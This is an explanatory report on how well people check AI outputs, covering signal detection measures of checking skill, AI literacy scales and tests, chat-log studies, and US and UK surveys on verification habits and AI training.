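# Unequal skill in checking AI outputs, and what it means for human oversight

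## What checking an AI's output asks of a person

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person can examine, correct, reject or stop what an AI system produces. Usually, an AI drafts a summary, a diagnosis or a contract clause, and an employee, the checker, reads the draft before anyone acts on it. Many organisations rely on this safeguard, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk systems. It protects people only to the extent that the checker can tell a good output from a bad one and makes the effort to do so.

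For example, two colleagues in a hospital planning office might each receive an AI model's one-page summary of a forty-page report on outpatient clinics. The summary is accurate except for one line, which puts missed appointments at 12% where the report has 21%. The first colleague finds the summary clear and copies the figure into a staffing proposal. The second notices that 12% is lower than at any clinic she has worked with, so she opens the report and finds the table. She caught the error because she had something to compare the figure with and spent two minutes checking it, though her colleague may know as much about AI as she does, or more.

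In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants dealt inadequately with the errors, while the others caught them in the same drafts.

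### Four abilities that can come apart

In *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the European Commission lists the lack of a shared definition of AI literacy as one of the obstacles to teaching it. The term tends to cover several abilities, and a person can have one without the others.

AI literacy here means knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use them and judge their outputs. The OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for primary and secondary schools, also includes critical evaluation of outputs in its definition, and one competence on the OECD / European Union list is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an output. Such a framework describes what people should be able to do, which, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, is different from what they can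 do. Someone may know that language models hallucinate, or produce fluent false statements, and still miss a hallucination in their own work under time pressure.

Airline pilots showed the same gap between knowledge and action long before chatbots. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message from the computer. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

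AI fluency is practical ease in working with AI tools, which may or may not include checking what they produce. A widely used framework by the academics Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller divides it into four skills, which are roughly delegation (choosing what to hand over), description (explaining what one wants), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (using the result responsibly). Only discernment is about checking, and it does not always improve with the others. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for 11 fluent behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When a conversation produced a finished item such as a document or code, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because conversation logs do not record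 checks made elsewhere. When Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had taken part in its Claude Academy, checking most often meant comparing the output with something outside the conversation, such as a source, a test or another person.

Verification skill is the ability to tell correct AI output from incorrect output on a given task, with the effort one is willing to spend. A high catch rate is not proof of it, since a checker who rejects everything catches every error. For this reason Peh and colleagues model checking with signal detection theory, which separates a person's power to discriminate from a general readiness to object. In its standard form the theory needs two numbers: H, the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and F, the share of right outputs that the checker also rejects. Discrimination is then

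d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A checker who rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.1. One who rejects 80% of both has a d′ of zero, with the same catch rate.

The words "on a given task" matter too, because some outputs are far easier to check than others. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, contrasts breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system marks a spot for the doctor to look at, with open-ended diagnosis, where it gives a conclusion in confident prose. Checking that conclusion may take much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that no trial has yet tested.

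Checking an AI's output depends heavily on domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject the output is about, such as radiology or contract law. *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026), which describes stages of AI literacy in higher education, states that without medical knowledge, nobody can assess whether an AI-generated diagnosis is reasonable.

### Three hard cases

Someone who is skilled at prompting but knows no medicine might ask a chatbot whether her father can safely combine two drugs. She gives the doses, asks for reasons, and then asks for the best objection to the answer. This will expose some errors, such as a contradiction between two replies. But if the answer is coherent and wrong, her prompting skill will do little to help her detect the error, and she will need a source outside the conversation, such as a leaflet or a pharmacist.

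*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to grade about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, the newest with GPT-4.1-mini. Among the most fluent users, 64% of conversations contained at least one sign of failure, compared with 24% among the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible in the conversation, for instance because the user objected, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Fluent users therefore seem to notice more failures, though this is partly a result of the method, because pushing back and refining an answer count towards a high fluency grade and also make failures visible. The study did not measure domain expertise, so its figures don't show how fluent users fare on subjects they don't know.

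A senior doctor who has never used a chatbot has the opposite profile. She will spot an absurd dose at a glance, but she may not know that a model can invent a reference complete with a plausible journal and year, or that the wording of a question can sway the answer. She has learned from years of supervision how junior doctors go wrong, but a model's mistakes may not follow the same pattern. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts a well-known failure in law, in which lawyers submitted a brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. Their professional training did not prevent the mistake, even though any of them could have looked the cases up.

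Some experts know both the subject and the tool but have no time to check its output. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At twenty patients a day, that editing would take an hour and a half. Checking can be worth the time, since human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that is not on the page, which is difficult in a hurry.

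*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. This expert lacks the knowledge, which according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) covers the system, its present state and the consequences of stepping in. She could get all of it from the patient's file, but her schedule leaves no time to open it. If the hospital still counts her signature as a check, it has what Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call an illusion of control: she is responsible but lacks the means to prevent harm.

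### Accepting and rejecting

Whatever the checker's abilities, a simple encounter with an AI output ends in one of four ways.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: a good answer goes to waste |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error gets through | Appropriate rejection: the checker catches the error |

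The labels follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), where appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death.

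All four cells describe behaviour, which Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish from trust, because a person may distrust a system but accept its answer to save time. They also observe that a language model's output can be partly correct, so a whole output may not fit in one cell. The hospital summary had one wrong line, and the sensible response was to fix that line and keep the rest. For long outputs, the table therefore applies to each claim separately.

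People can rely on an AI both too little and too much on the same task. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams played a question-answering game with two AI advisers. They failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped, and they abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with one. A strong team leaned towards under-reliance and a weak team towards over-reliance, so a warning to "trust the AI less" would have suited only the weak team. When both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%. The over-reliance rates cover only cases where the team had the right answer first. An office worker reading a summary often has no answer of her own to abandon, so we can infer little about her from the game.

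Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The idea comes from 1990s aviation research, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors pilots make when they rely on automated cues instead of vigilantly seeking information themselves. In a simulated flying task in Skitka's *Automation*, students with a computer aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while students with only the gauges missed 0.18.

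Automation bias is one of several causes of over-reliance. The colleague who copied the 12% had no contrary evidence in front of him and may not have known that the figure was odd.

### The argument for human review

The case for relying on human review is rarely written out in full. It needs something like the following premises.

1. People check AI outputs before they use them.
2. Those who check can recognise errors.
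3. When they cannot recognise errors, they know that they cannot.
4. Where people fall short in any of this, training can close the shortfall.
5. Failing that, organisations can arrange work so that capable people check what matters.

Therefore, human review makes AI use safe.

The argument still holds without some of its premises. Suppose that a nurse cannot judge whether an AI-suggested dose is right. If she knows this, she asks the pharmacist and no harm is done. Psychologists call the match between how confident people are and how often they are right calibration, and good calibration can make up for much missing skill. If the nurse wrongly believes that she can judge the dose, she does not ask. Her employer then has to decide in advance who checks which outputs, which requires knowing who can check what. Asking the staff will not settle this, because their judgment of their own ability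 is what is in doubt, though most existing AI literacy scales rely on self-ratings. The fallback in premise 5 therefore implicitly requires that someone can identify the capable people.

Much also depends on what "safe" means. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a reviewer who catches one error in five is doing some good, provided that she does not spoil too many correct outputs. But an organisation that puts an AI into use because a human will review it usually needs the errors that remain after review to be few enough for the stakes. That depends on more than the reviewer. In Gaube and colleagues' account, the errors must be ones a person can detect, the overseer must be able to detect them, and the intervention must work.

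### What an average catch rate conceals

An organisation that has measured how well its staff catch AI errors can still be falsely reassured by the result. In an invented example, an AI system is wrong in 10% of its outputs. Half the staff catch 80% of the errors they encounter and the other half catch 20%, so the average catch rate is 50%. Both halves get equally difficult outputs, and whoever catches an error also corrects it. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs, first with both halves using the system equally and then with the weaker checkers producing three quarters of the output.

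| | Equal use | Weaker half produces three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs reaching stronger checkers | 50 | 25 |
| of which uncaught | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs reaching weaker checkers | 50 | 75 |
| of which uncaught | 40 | 60 |
| Total wrong and uncaught | 50 (5%) | 65 (6.5%) |

Nobody's skill has changed between the two columns. A test of the whole staff would return an average of 50% both times, yet the share of errors that someone catches has dropped from 50% to 35%. If w is the weaker half's share of the output, the proportion of outputs that are wrong and uncaught is

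0.10 × [0.8w + 0.2(1 − w)] = 0.02 + 0.06w,

which runs from 2% when only the stronger checkers use the system to 8% when only the weaker ones do. Those are also the odds facing a client whose file lands on one desk or the other, even under equal use, when the firm as a whole reports 5%. A better model shrinks all of these figures in proportion. With an AI that errs in 1% of outputs, the totals in the table would be 0.5% and 0.65%, and the uneven pattern of use would still add 30% to the errors that get through.

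The halves are artificially neat, but early laboratory work found wide differences between checkers. Skitka also planted six errors of another kind, in which the computer aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. On average they followed 3.92 of the six bad instructions. One student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the session's 100 events than students without it, 88.67 against 83.68 on average, but those totals don't show which students would follow the aid when it was wrong.

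## How AI literacy and checking skill are measured

The hospital in the earlier example might want to know in advance which of its planners would catch a wrong figure in an AI summary. It could ask them how carefully they check, test what they know about AI, read their chatbot logs, or give each of them a summary with a known error. These methods can rank the same people differently.

### Self-ratings

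Much of the work on AI literacy draws on two frameworks. Long and Magerko (2020) list 17 competencies for understanding and using AI. Ng and colleagues (2021) reviewed 30 studies and divided AI literacy into four parts: understanding how AI works; using it; judging it and making things with it; and ethics. The easiest way to score people on such a list is to have them rate themselves on each part. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a systematic review from mid-2024 that found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings.

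Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan a questionnaire and a test, both based on the framework of Ng and colleagues. On the questionnaire, teachers rated their agreement with statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". On the test, they had to pick, for example, the classroom task that calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. Correlations between self-ratings and test scores ran from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Teachers' ratings of how well they evaluate AI correlated at only 0.10 with their scores on judging what AI can do. Unreliable measurement lowers correlations, but the standard correction would raise even the highest to only about 0.3. Teachers erred in both directions. One group of 43 rated themselves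 highly and scored lower, while another 59 rated themselves low and scored about average.

Verí pooled three studies and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-ratings and performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of one questionnaire, so other questionnaires may predict performance somewhat better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that self-ratings also failed to predict how students in a French school workshop used a language model or how well they did. An employer who chose checkers by their self-ratings would therefore be choosing almost at random.

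Questions about habits might work better than questions about ability, since people can know that they rarely open sources even if they don't know how well they would judge them. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, took this approach in their 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, which they developed over six studies with 1,341 participants. Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five items concern verification, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". Four concern the motivation to understand how AI arrives at its answers, and four concern reflection on responsible use, including AI's effects on society and the environment. The total is the mean of the three subscale scores, so people can raise their total by reflecting more on AI's environmental effects,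 even if they don't check its outputs. In the scale's favour, scores held fairly steady over one and two weeks and had almost no relation to a tendency to give socially approved answers.

In the last of the six studies, 191 adults filled in the scale and then judged 12 prepared statements, half of them false, in a chatbot interface that ran on GPT-4o. Half the statements came with a working link to relevant evidence. The others had a broken link, an irrelevant link or no link. Participants marked each statement as correct, incorrect or unsure. People who scored one point higher on the five-point scale were on average 6.9 percentage points more accurate, a difference of less than one statement out of 12. Scores accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy and only 2% of the variation in how much checking people reported afterwards.

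The relation was strongest for statements without usable evidence, where each additional scale point was associated with 10.3 percentage points higher accuracy. Where the link worked and was relevant, the difference was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Lau and colleagues infer that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. But "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so someone who sensibly withheld judgement got the same score as someone who was fooled. People more willing to commit to an answer would benefit from this rule even if they checked no better. The study also did not measure what participants already knew about the topics, which may have mattered more than any habit for some of them.

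### Knowledge tests

Knowledge tests have right answers, so overconfidence alone cannot raise a person's score. *GLAT* (2024) presents a 20-item multiple-choice test about generative AI. Students' scores on it predicted their performance on chatbot-assisted tasks, even after the researchers controlled for baseline performance and skill at reading charts and graphs. Self-rated proficiency with ChatGPT did not predict performance. That comparison included only 83 students, but knowledge tests also correlate far more strongly with one another than with self-ratings. In a sample of 514 German-speaking adults that Verí describes, scores on a 51-item test correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at 0.04 with self-ratings. Noise in the tests is therefore unlikely to explain their weak correlation with self-ratings.

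A person can still do well with a chatbot's help without being good at catching its errors, because asking good questions may lead to fewer wrong answers. Some test questions also depend on vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues point out that *GLAT* has items on tokenization, which is how a model splits text into pieces, and on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model uses documents it has looked up. Teachers may get these wrong because they have never seen the terms. The planner who noticed that 12% was too low could fail both items, and her score would not reflect the knowledge of outpatient clinics that alerted her.

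### Records of behaviour

Conversation logs show how people use AI when they aren't being tested. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index started from a list of 24 behaviours, only 11 of which can be seen in a conversation. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked 9,830 conversations for each of the 11 behaviours. Users refined or built on an answer in 85.7% of the conversations, but checked facts in only 8.7%.

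All three behaviours that involve judging Claude's output were rarer when Claude had produced a finished item, such as a document or a program:

| | Conversations without a finished item | Conversations with one | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notices missing context | 21.0% | 15.8% | −5.2 |
| User checks facts | 9.2% | 5.5% | −3.7 |
| User questions the reasoning | 16.2% | 13.0% | −3.1 (from unrounded figures) |

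The sample included 1,209 conversations with a finished item, so chance is unlikely to explain falls of this size. The cause is less clear, and Anthropic raises three possibilities. A polished document may look as if it needs no checking. Some of these users were probably designing a screen layout, where there are few facts to check, and others may have tested a program by running it. Anthropic also cautions that the sample covers a single week and only people who had longer exchanges with Claude, who were probably early adopters at ease with AI.

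The larger difficulty is that chat logs still do not record checking done outside the chat or in the user's head. In a log, the planner who paused at the 12% and opened the original report would look the same as the colleague who copied the figure. Logs also do not show whether the output was wrong, so a user who challenges everything Claude writes would appear to be an excellent checker.

### Tasks with known answers

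Researchers can only measure whether people catch errors if they know where the errors are, so they usually plant some. This has become harder as models have improved. Peh and colleagues are developing a work test in which candidates may use an AI assistant. When they gave their model a draft with planted errors together with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. Candidates who paste everything into the chatbot and send back the reply would get full marks for checking that the AI did. That might be a perfectly good way to check a draft at work, but the score would be a poor measure of the candidate's own skill.

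Suppose someone who copies the AI's answer passes a question with probability g, and people of a given ability pass it with probability P. The question then gives only a fraction 1 − g/P of the information about those people that it would give if copying never worked. For example, if copying succeeds 40% of the time and these people pass 80% of the time, the question gives half as much information.

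In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) use a statistical model to separate the person's contribution from the AI's. They reanalysed 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered questions alone, usually three, and then nine more with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%.

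Their model gives each person i two abilities, θᵢ for working alone and κᵢ for working with the AI. Each question j has a difficulty βⱼ for people on their own, and γⱼ is the change in that difficulty when they have the AI. The probability of a right answer is

alone: logistic(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with the AI: logistic(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ),

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Since the same questions appear in both settings, the model can tell a person who works well with AI from one who happened to draw easy questions. On average, people improved by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with Llama.

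Several results suggest that a high κ doesn't only mean that someone copies the AI's answers. After Riedl and Weidmann controlled for how often the AI alone got each question right, 53% of the variance in κ remained. People also did better with the AI than alone on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, 1,621 people either worked alone or received fixed AI recommendations and could not ask the AI questions. The gain disappeared in this dataset, and on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. At least part of the benefit in the first dataset therefore seems to have come from exchanging messages with the AI.

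Working with the AI reduced the variance in people's ability by 59%. When people work alone on questions that the average person gets right three times out of four, someone one standard deviation above average would get about 91% right, and someone one standard deviation below about 48%. With the AI, on questions that the average person using it also gets right three times out of four, the figures would be about 87% and 58%. People also rank differently with the AI than without it, because the two abilities correlate at only 0.34. Even on a cautious estimate, at least 38% of the variance in ability with the AI cannot be predicted from ability without it. People whose prompts took account of what the AI did and did not know tended to do better with it, but no better by themselves.

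These results don't identify which individuals collaborate well with AI. Three solo answers are too few to rank anyone, and Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals. κ also covers more than verification skill, since it includes asking well and knowing when to hand a question over. Both models date from 2024, and an AI that gets nearly every question right would leave much less for the person to add.

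On some tasks in the fixed-advice data, people differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. This matters when testing checkers, because a person who defers to everything will seem more or less skilled depending on how good the model is.

### Rejecting more is not the same as checking better

Signal detection theory keeps the readiness to reject apart from the ability to tell right from wrong, which the sensitivity d′ measures. The measure of readiness uses the same two rates, the hit rate H (wrong outputs rejected) and the false-alarm rate F (right outputs rejected):

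c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is positive for a checker who is slow to reject and negative for one who is quick to do so.

Suppose a checker receives 100 AI outputs, 20 of them wrong. The table shows invented results for her at the start, after a warning to trust the AI less, and after she instead learns to compare figures with their source.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | H | F | d′ | c | Correct decisions (of 100) |
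|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 8 | 50% | 10% | 1.3 | 0.6 | 82 |
| After the warning | 16 | 26 | 80% | 32.5% | 1.3 | −0.2 | 70 |
| After learning to compare | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 88 |

After the warning, she accepts 58 outputs instead of 82. She catches six more errors but also rejects 18 more good outputs, so she is no better at telling good outputs from bad ones. The extra caution may be worthwhile for drug doses but a waste of time for meeting notes. If a test counted only the errors she caught, she would score the same after the warning as after learning to compare. If it counted only how many outputs she accepted, she would seem most careful after the warning.

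People in experiments often resemble the checker after the warning. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with 1,229 participants, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Most of the AI systems were classifiers rather than chatbots, and across the datasets the AI was right 77% of the time. When participants disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice in 80% of the cases where it was wrong and 66% of the cases where it was right. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. (Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.) In the dataset on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a warning to trust the AI less would have made people less accurate.

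A low d′ can reflect poor working conditions rather than poor skill. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring AI as signal detection, note that a badly designed interface or too little time can keep people from noticing the relevant cues. The estimate is also rough when a task contains few errors. For example, a checker who catches all six planted errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number planted, giving 6.5/7, or about 93%. They also advise estimating sensitivity over several tasks.

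How ready a checker ought to be to reject depends on how common errors are and what they cost. In the formula that Peh and colleagues give, objecting pays off when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (value of passing a right output + cost of rejecting it) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of missing it).

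In the fact-checking task of Lau and colleagues, half the statements were false, so the first factor was 1. With an AI that errs once in 100 outputs, it is 99. If a checker kept the 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the table, she would reject 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and 99 of the 990 right ones in every 1,000. More than nine in ten of her rejections would be mistaken. In theory, d′ stays the same as errors become rarer, but a sensible checker's H and F both fall. A catch rate measured with many planted errors may therefore overstate the share of errors the same person would catch at work.

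## Who checks AI output and who has been trained to

The argument for human review starts from the premise that people check AI outputs before using them. Most of the evidence for this comes from surveys in which people describe their own habits or employers describe their staff's. These surveys can show how common respondents say checking is, but not how many errors it catches.

### What the American public reports

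Researchers at Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public service advertising, ran one of the more detailed surveys. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States online between 8 and 14 May 2025. The sample matched the census on age, gender, race or ethnicity, region and household income. About 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. People who used generative AI were about as aware of its mistakes as people who didn't.

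Kelley and colleagues then asked an open-ended question about whether people check the results, and if so why and how. They received 951 answers, almost exactly the number of respondents who said they use generative AI. In 75% of the 890 usable answers, people said they check at least some of the time. This figure therefore seems to describe users who had something to say about checking, not the American public as a whole.

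The 75% also covers very different habits. Only 13% said they always check, while 28% said yes without specifying how often. Another 24% said they check rarely or not at all. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know.

A quarter of the 890 described comparing the output with other sources, such as a search engine, the links that the AI supplied or a second AI tool. This is a minimum, since people may do so without mentioning it in a short written answer, but it is far below 75%. The gap matters because people who only read an answer through will catch a wrong tone or an absurd number but seldom a plausible falsehood. Kelley and colleagues point out that if people check only when something looks suspicious, they never check the errors that are hard to spot.

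People who frequently check AI output said they had caught mistakes before or would have to answer for the result. One said company policy required it. Among those who don't check, some use AI only for entertainment or other things that don't matter, which is a good reason not to check. Others trust the tool because it draws on the whole internet, but a model can misstate its sources, so this is a poor reason. A few checked at first but stopped after the answers kept turning out well. Several said checking defeats the purpose, or as one put it, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". That objection is harder to dismiss, because if checking an answer takes as long as finding it, the AI has saved no time.

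People who called themselves very familiar with AI had 2.3 times the odds of placing high trust in its results, compared with people who didn't know the technology. But they also had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it makes mistakes often or very often. (Multiplying the odds by 2.3 would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.) Both estimates allow for how much people use AI and how useful, exciting or worrying they find it. Both are imprecise, and the one for trust could be as low as 1.04.

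The two findings can both be true of one person, who may expect many errors overall but still trust the tool for tasks it has done well for her. Or the people most familiar with AI may include separate groups of enthusiasts and sceptics. The published results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, familiarity doesn't reliably predict how warily someone will read an output. Perceived usefulness was more strongly linked to trust. People who found AI very useful had 21 times the odds of trusting it compared with those who found it useless, and they expected fewer mistakes. Demographics explained less than 4% of the variation, so an employer could not guess how much someone trusts AI from their age or income.

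Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, so telling them again may achieve little. Kelley and colleagues showed respondents sample notices and let them highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". People who find a notice helpful may still not act on it, and some respondents wanted to know how they were supposed to verify anything quickly.

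### Why workplace polls disagree

Surveys of workers produce headlines that are unlikely to all be true. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, August 2026) reported that 97% of workers put human judgment first. The headline of *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, October 2026) said that "barely any workers are verifying information given to them by AI".

Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* is the source of another widely quoted figure, that 35% of workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The company, which sells a résumé-writing tool, asked 1,012 employed US adults to report their own habits in December 2025 through Pollfish, an online survey platform. The 35% combines the 18% who said they usually trust the output as it is and the 17% who said they review it only when something seems off. Another 25% said they review it most of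 the time, and 40% said they review it every time.

Much of the alarm comes from how Resume Now decided who counts as checking. Kelley and colleagues would probably have counted someone who checks when something seems off as checking at least sometimes. By that rule, 82% of Resume Now's respondents check, compared with 75% in the public survey. The gap is far wider for people who say they always check, at 40% in Resume Now's survey and 13% in the public survey. Some of this gap is due to the question format, because people choosing from a list can tick "every time", while people writing a sentence may not think to say how often they check.

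It is also unclear whose habits the 35% describes. In the same poll, 59% said they had not used AI tools for work, yet the answers about reviewing add up to 100%. Resume Now does not say whether it asked that question only of people who use AI. If everyone answered, many were describing what they imagine they would do. Some respondents seem to have read the questions differently, since 52% said AI plays a role in their typical working week, but only 40% said they had used AI tools for work.

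The 97% appears to come from another poll by the same company. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) links that poll to Resume Now. The figure concerns whether workers start with human judgment before turning to AI. Someone can do that and still paste in the AI's answer without reading it, so the 97% does not contradict the 35%.

Employers' answers are more reassuring. For *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees, held between February and May 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported "significant input or checking" by humans, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. The wording combines checking an output with contributing to it, so a firm whose staff write long prompts could honestly choose "significant". The interviewers also spoke to whoever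 was responsible for technology, and that person may not know what colleagues do. DSIT acknowledges that the survey misses AI use that employers don't know about.

| Survey | Who answered | More checking | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues, May 2025 | 890 people in the US, in their own words | 75% at least sometimes | 24% rarely or not at all |
| Resume Now, December 2025 | Employed US adults; 1,012 in the whole poll | 65% every time or most of the time | 35% only if something seems off, or usually not |
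| DSIT, February to May 2025 | 700 UK businesses that use AI | 84% significant or some input or checking | 12% a little or none |

DSIT followed the survey with 100 longer interviews, in which most businesses said that a human always reviews AI outputs. But this usually meant that whoever had used the AI was responsible for checking its output, and only a few firms had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One large business in DSIT's combined category of manufacturing, farming, mining and energy used ChatGPT to save time and considered oversight unnecessary. A firm may therefore report significant checking in good faith when it only expects each employee to check. How well this works depends on differences in employees' skill and effort, which the employer has not measured. The government has since repeated the research. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial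 intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) again covers human oversight and draws on interviews with 3,503 businesses from January to April 2026.

All three surveys rely on self-reports, and most people know they ought to check AI output, so the surveys probably overstate how often people do. The chat logs behind Anthropic's AI Fluency Index suggest far less checking, though they undercount it. The true rate probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two.

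### Three different figures of 11%

Statistics on training are just as easy to misread, and three British figures are all 11%. The best documented comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses*, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published in July 2026. In it, 11% of businesses with ten or more employees reported that more than half of their workforce had received AI-related training. The data come from a voluntary survey in June 2026, to which 38,637 businesses of all sizes responded, a response rate of 26.7%. The survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided education and health, so it doesn't cover bank staff or clinicians in public hospitals.

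Gentle (2026) quotes the figure correctly in *Workers need to learn how to question AI, not just use it*, an article about an education charity that had just launched its own AI qualifications. The 11% is a share of firms, not of workers. It also doesn't mean that 89% of firms using AI neglect their staff, because only 35% of businesses of that size use AI at all. If the 11% is a share of all businesses of that size, and all the firms that trained most of their staff use AI, they make up nearly a third of the firms that use it. A firm where two accountants use a chatbot also has little reason to train half its workforce.

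The second 11% comes from the UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a survey of 801 employers. It is the share whose staff had done any AI training in the previous 12 months, so an employer with one trained employee would count. The third comes from *Ai in Practice report 2026*, by the British law firm HCR Law, and is the share of *workers* who receive adequate training to use AI safely and effectively. The report appeared in June, before the ONS article, so it cannot be misquoting that article. But HCR Law also states in the same passage that 80% of UK businesses see AI as irrelevant to their work. In DSIT's survey, 80% neither used AI nor planned to, and 51% saw it as irrelevant. If HCR Law took its 80% from that survey, it misreported what the figure measured.

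ONS found that 62% of businesses that named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to adopting AI were training or retraining staff in AI skills. This figure is also easy to misuse, because it does not cover all businesses. Among businesses that reported no barriers, the share was about 26%.

HR Grapevine's *7 in 10 workers lack proper AI training* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of British employees for the software company The Access Group. Most of those who use AI at work had never had formal training in it. However, the article gives 70% as the share of users who say they are simply experimenting with the tools, which people with training can also do.

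### Who receives training

Larger firms seem to do more training. About 40% of medium-sized and large businesses told ONS that they were training or retraining existing staff to bring in AI skills. Larger firms also use AI more (49% of those with 250 or more employees, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten), so part of the difference may only reflect need. These figures support the view in *AI adoption rises in UK without widespread job losses* (Mitchell, 2026) that employers are more likely to retrain staff than to cut jobs. They don't show how many people in each firm were trained, or what they were taught.

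The clearest figures on age come from an Australian survey of over 2,000 workers, summarised in RMIT Online's *Your biggest AI risk may be your youngest employees* (2026). RMIT Online, the university's online arm, sells AI courses and ran the survey with Deloitte Access Economics. Only 48% of the workers had received any formal AI training from their employer. Among baby boomers, 52% had completed no AI training in the past year, compared with 22% among millennials. Boomers also had the lowest average AI literacy score, at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for millennials and Generation Z.

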